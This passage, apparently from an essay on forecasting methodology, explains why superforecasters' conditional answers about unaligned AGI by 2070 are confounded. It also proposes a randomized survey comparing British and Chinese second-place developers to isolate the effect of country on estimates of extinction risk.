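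McCaslin and colleagues found an example of this problem when they asked superforecasters about a future in which nobody has built an aligned AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' relative risk was 0.8, so on average they thought extinction would be less likely in that future. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would probably be no AGI at all. Their answer therefore doesn't show that alignment research is harmful. The arms-race question has the same weakness, because heavy spending by both governments would also be a sign of how AI was progressing.

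A better survey would hold those other things fixed by giving all forecasters the same account of what AI can do, how well researchers understand alignment and what accidents have happened. A random half would read that the second leading developer is in Britain, and the rest that it is in China. A difference between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk would then show how much forecasters think the developer's country matters. To isolate the effect of friendship, the account would also have to describe the British and Chinese developers as equally careful and equally good at guarding their systems, since many readers would otherwise assume that they were not.
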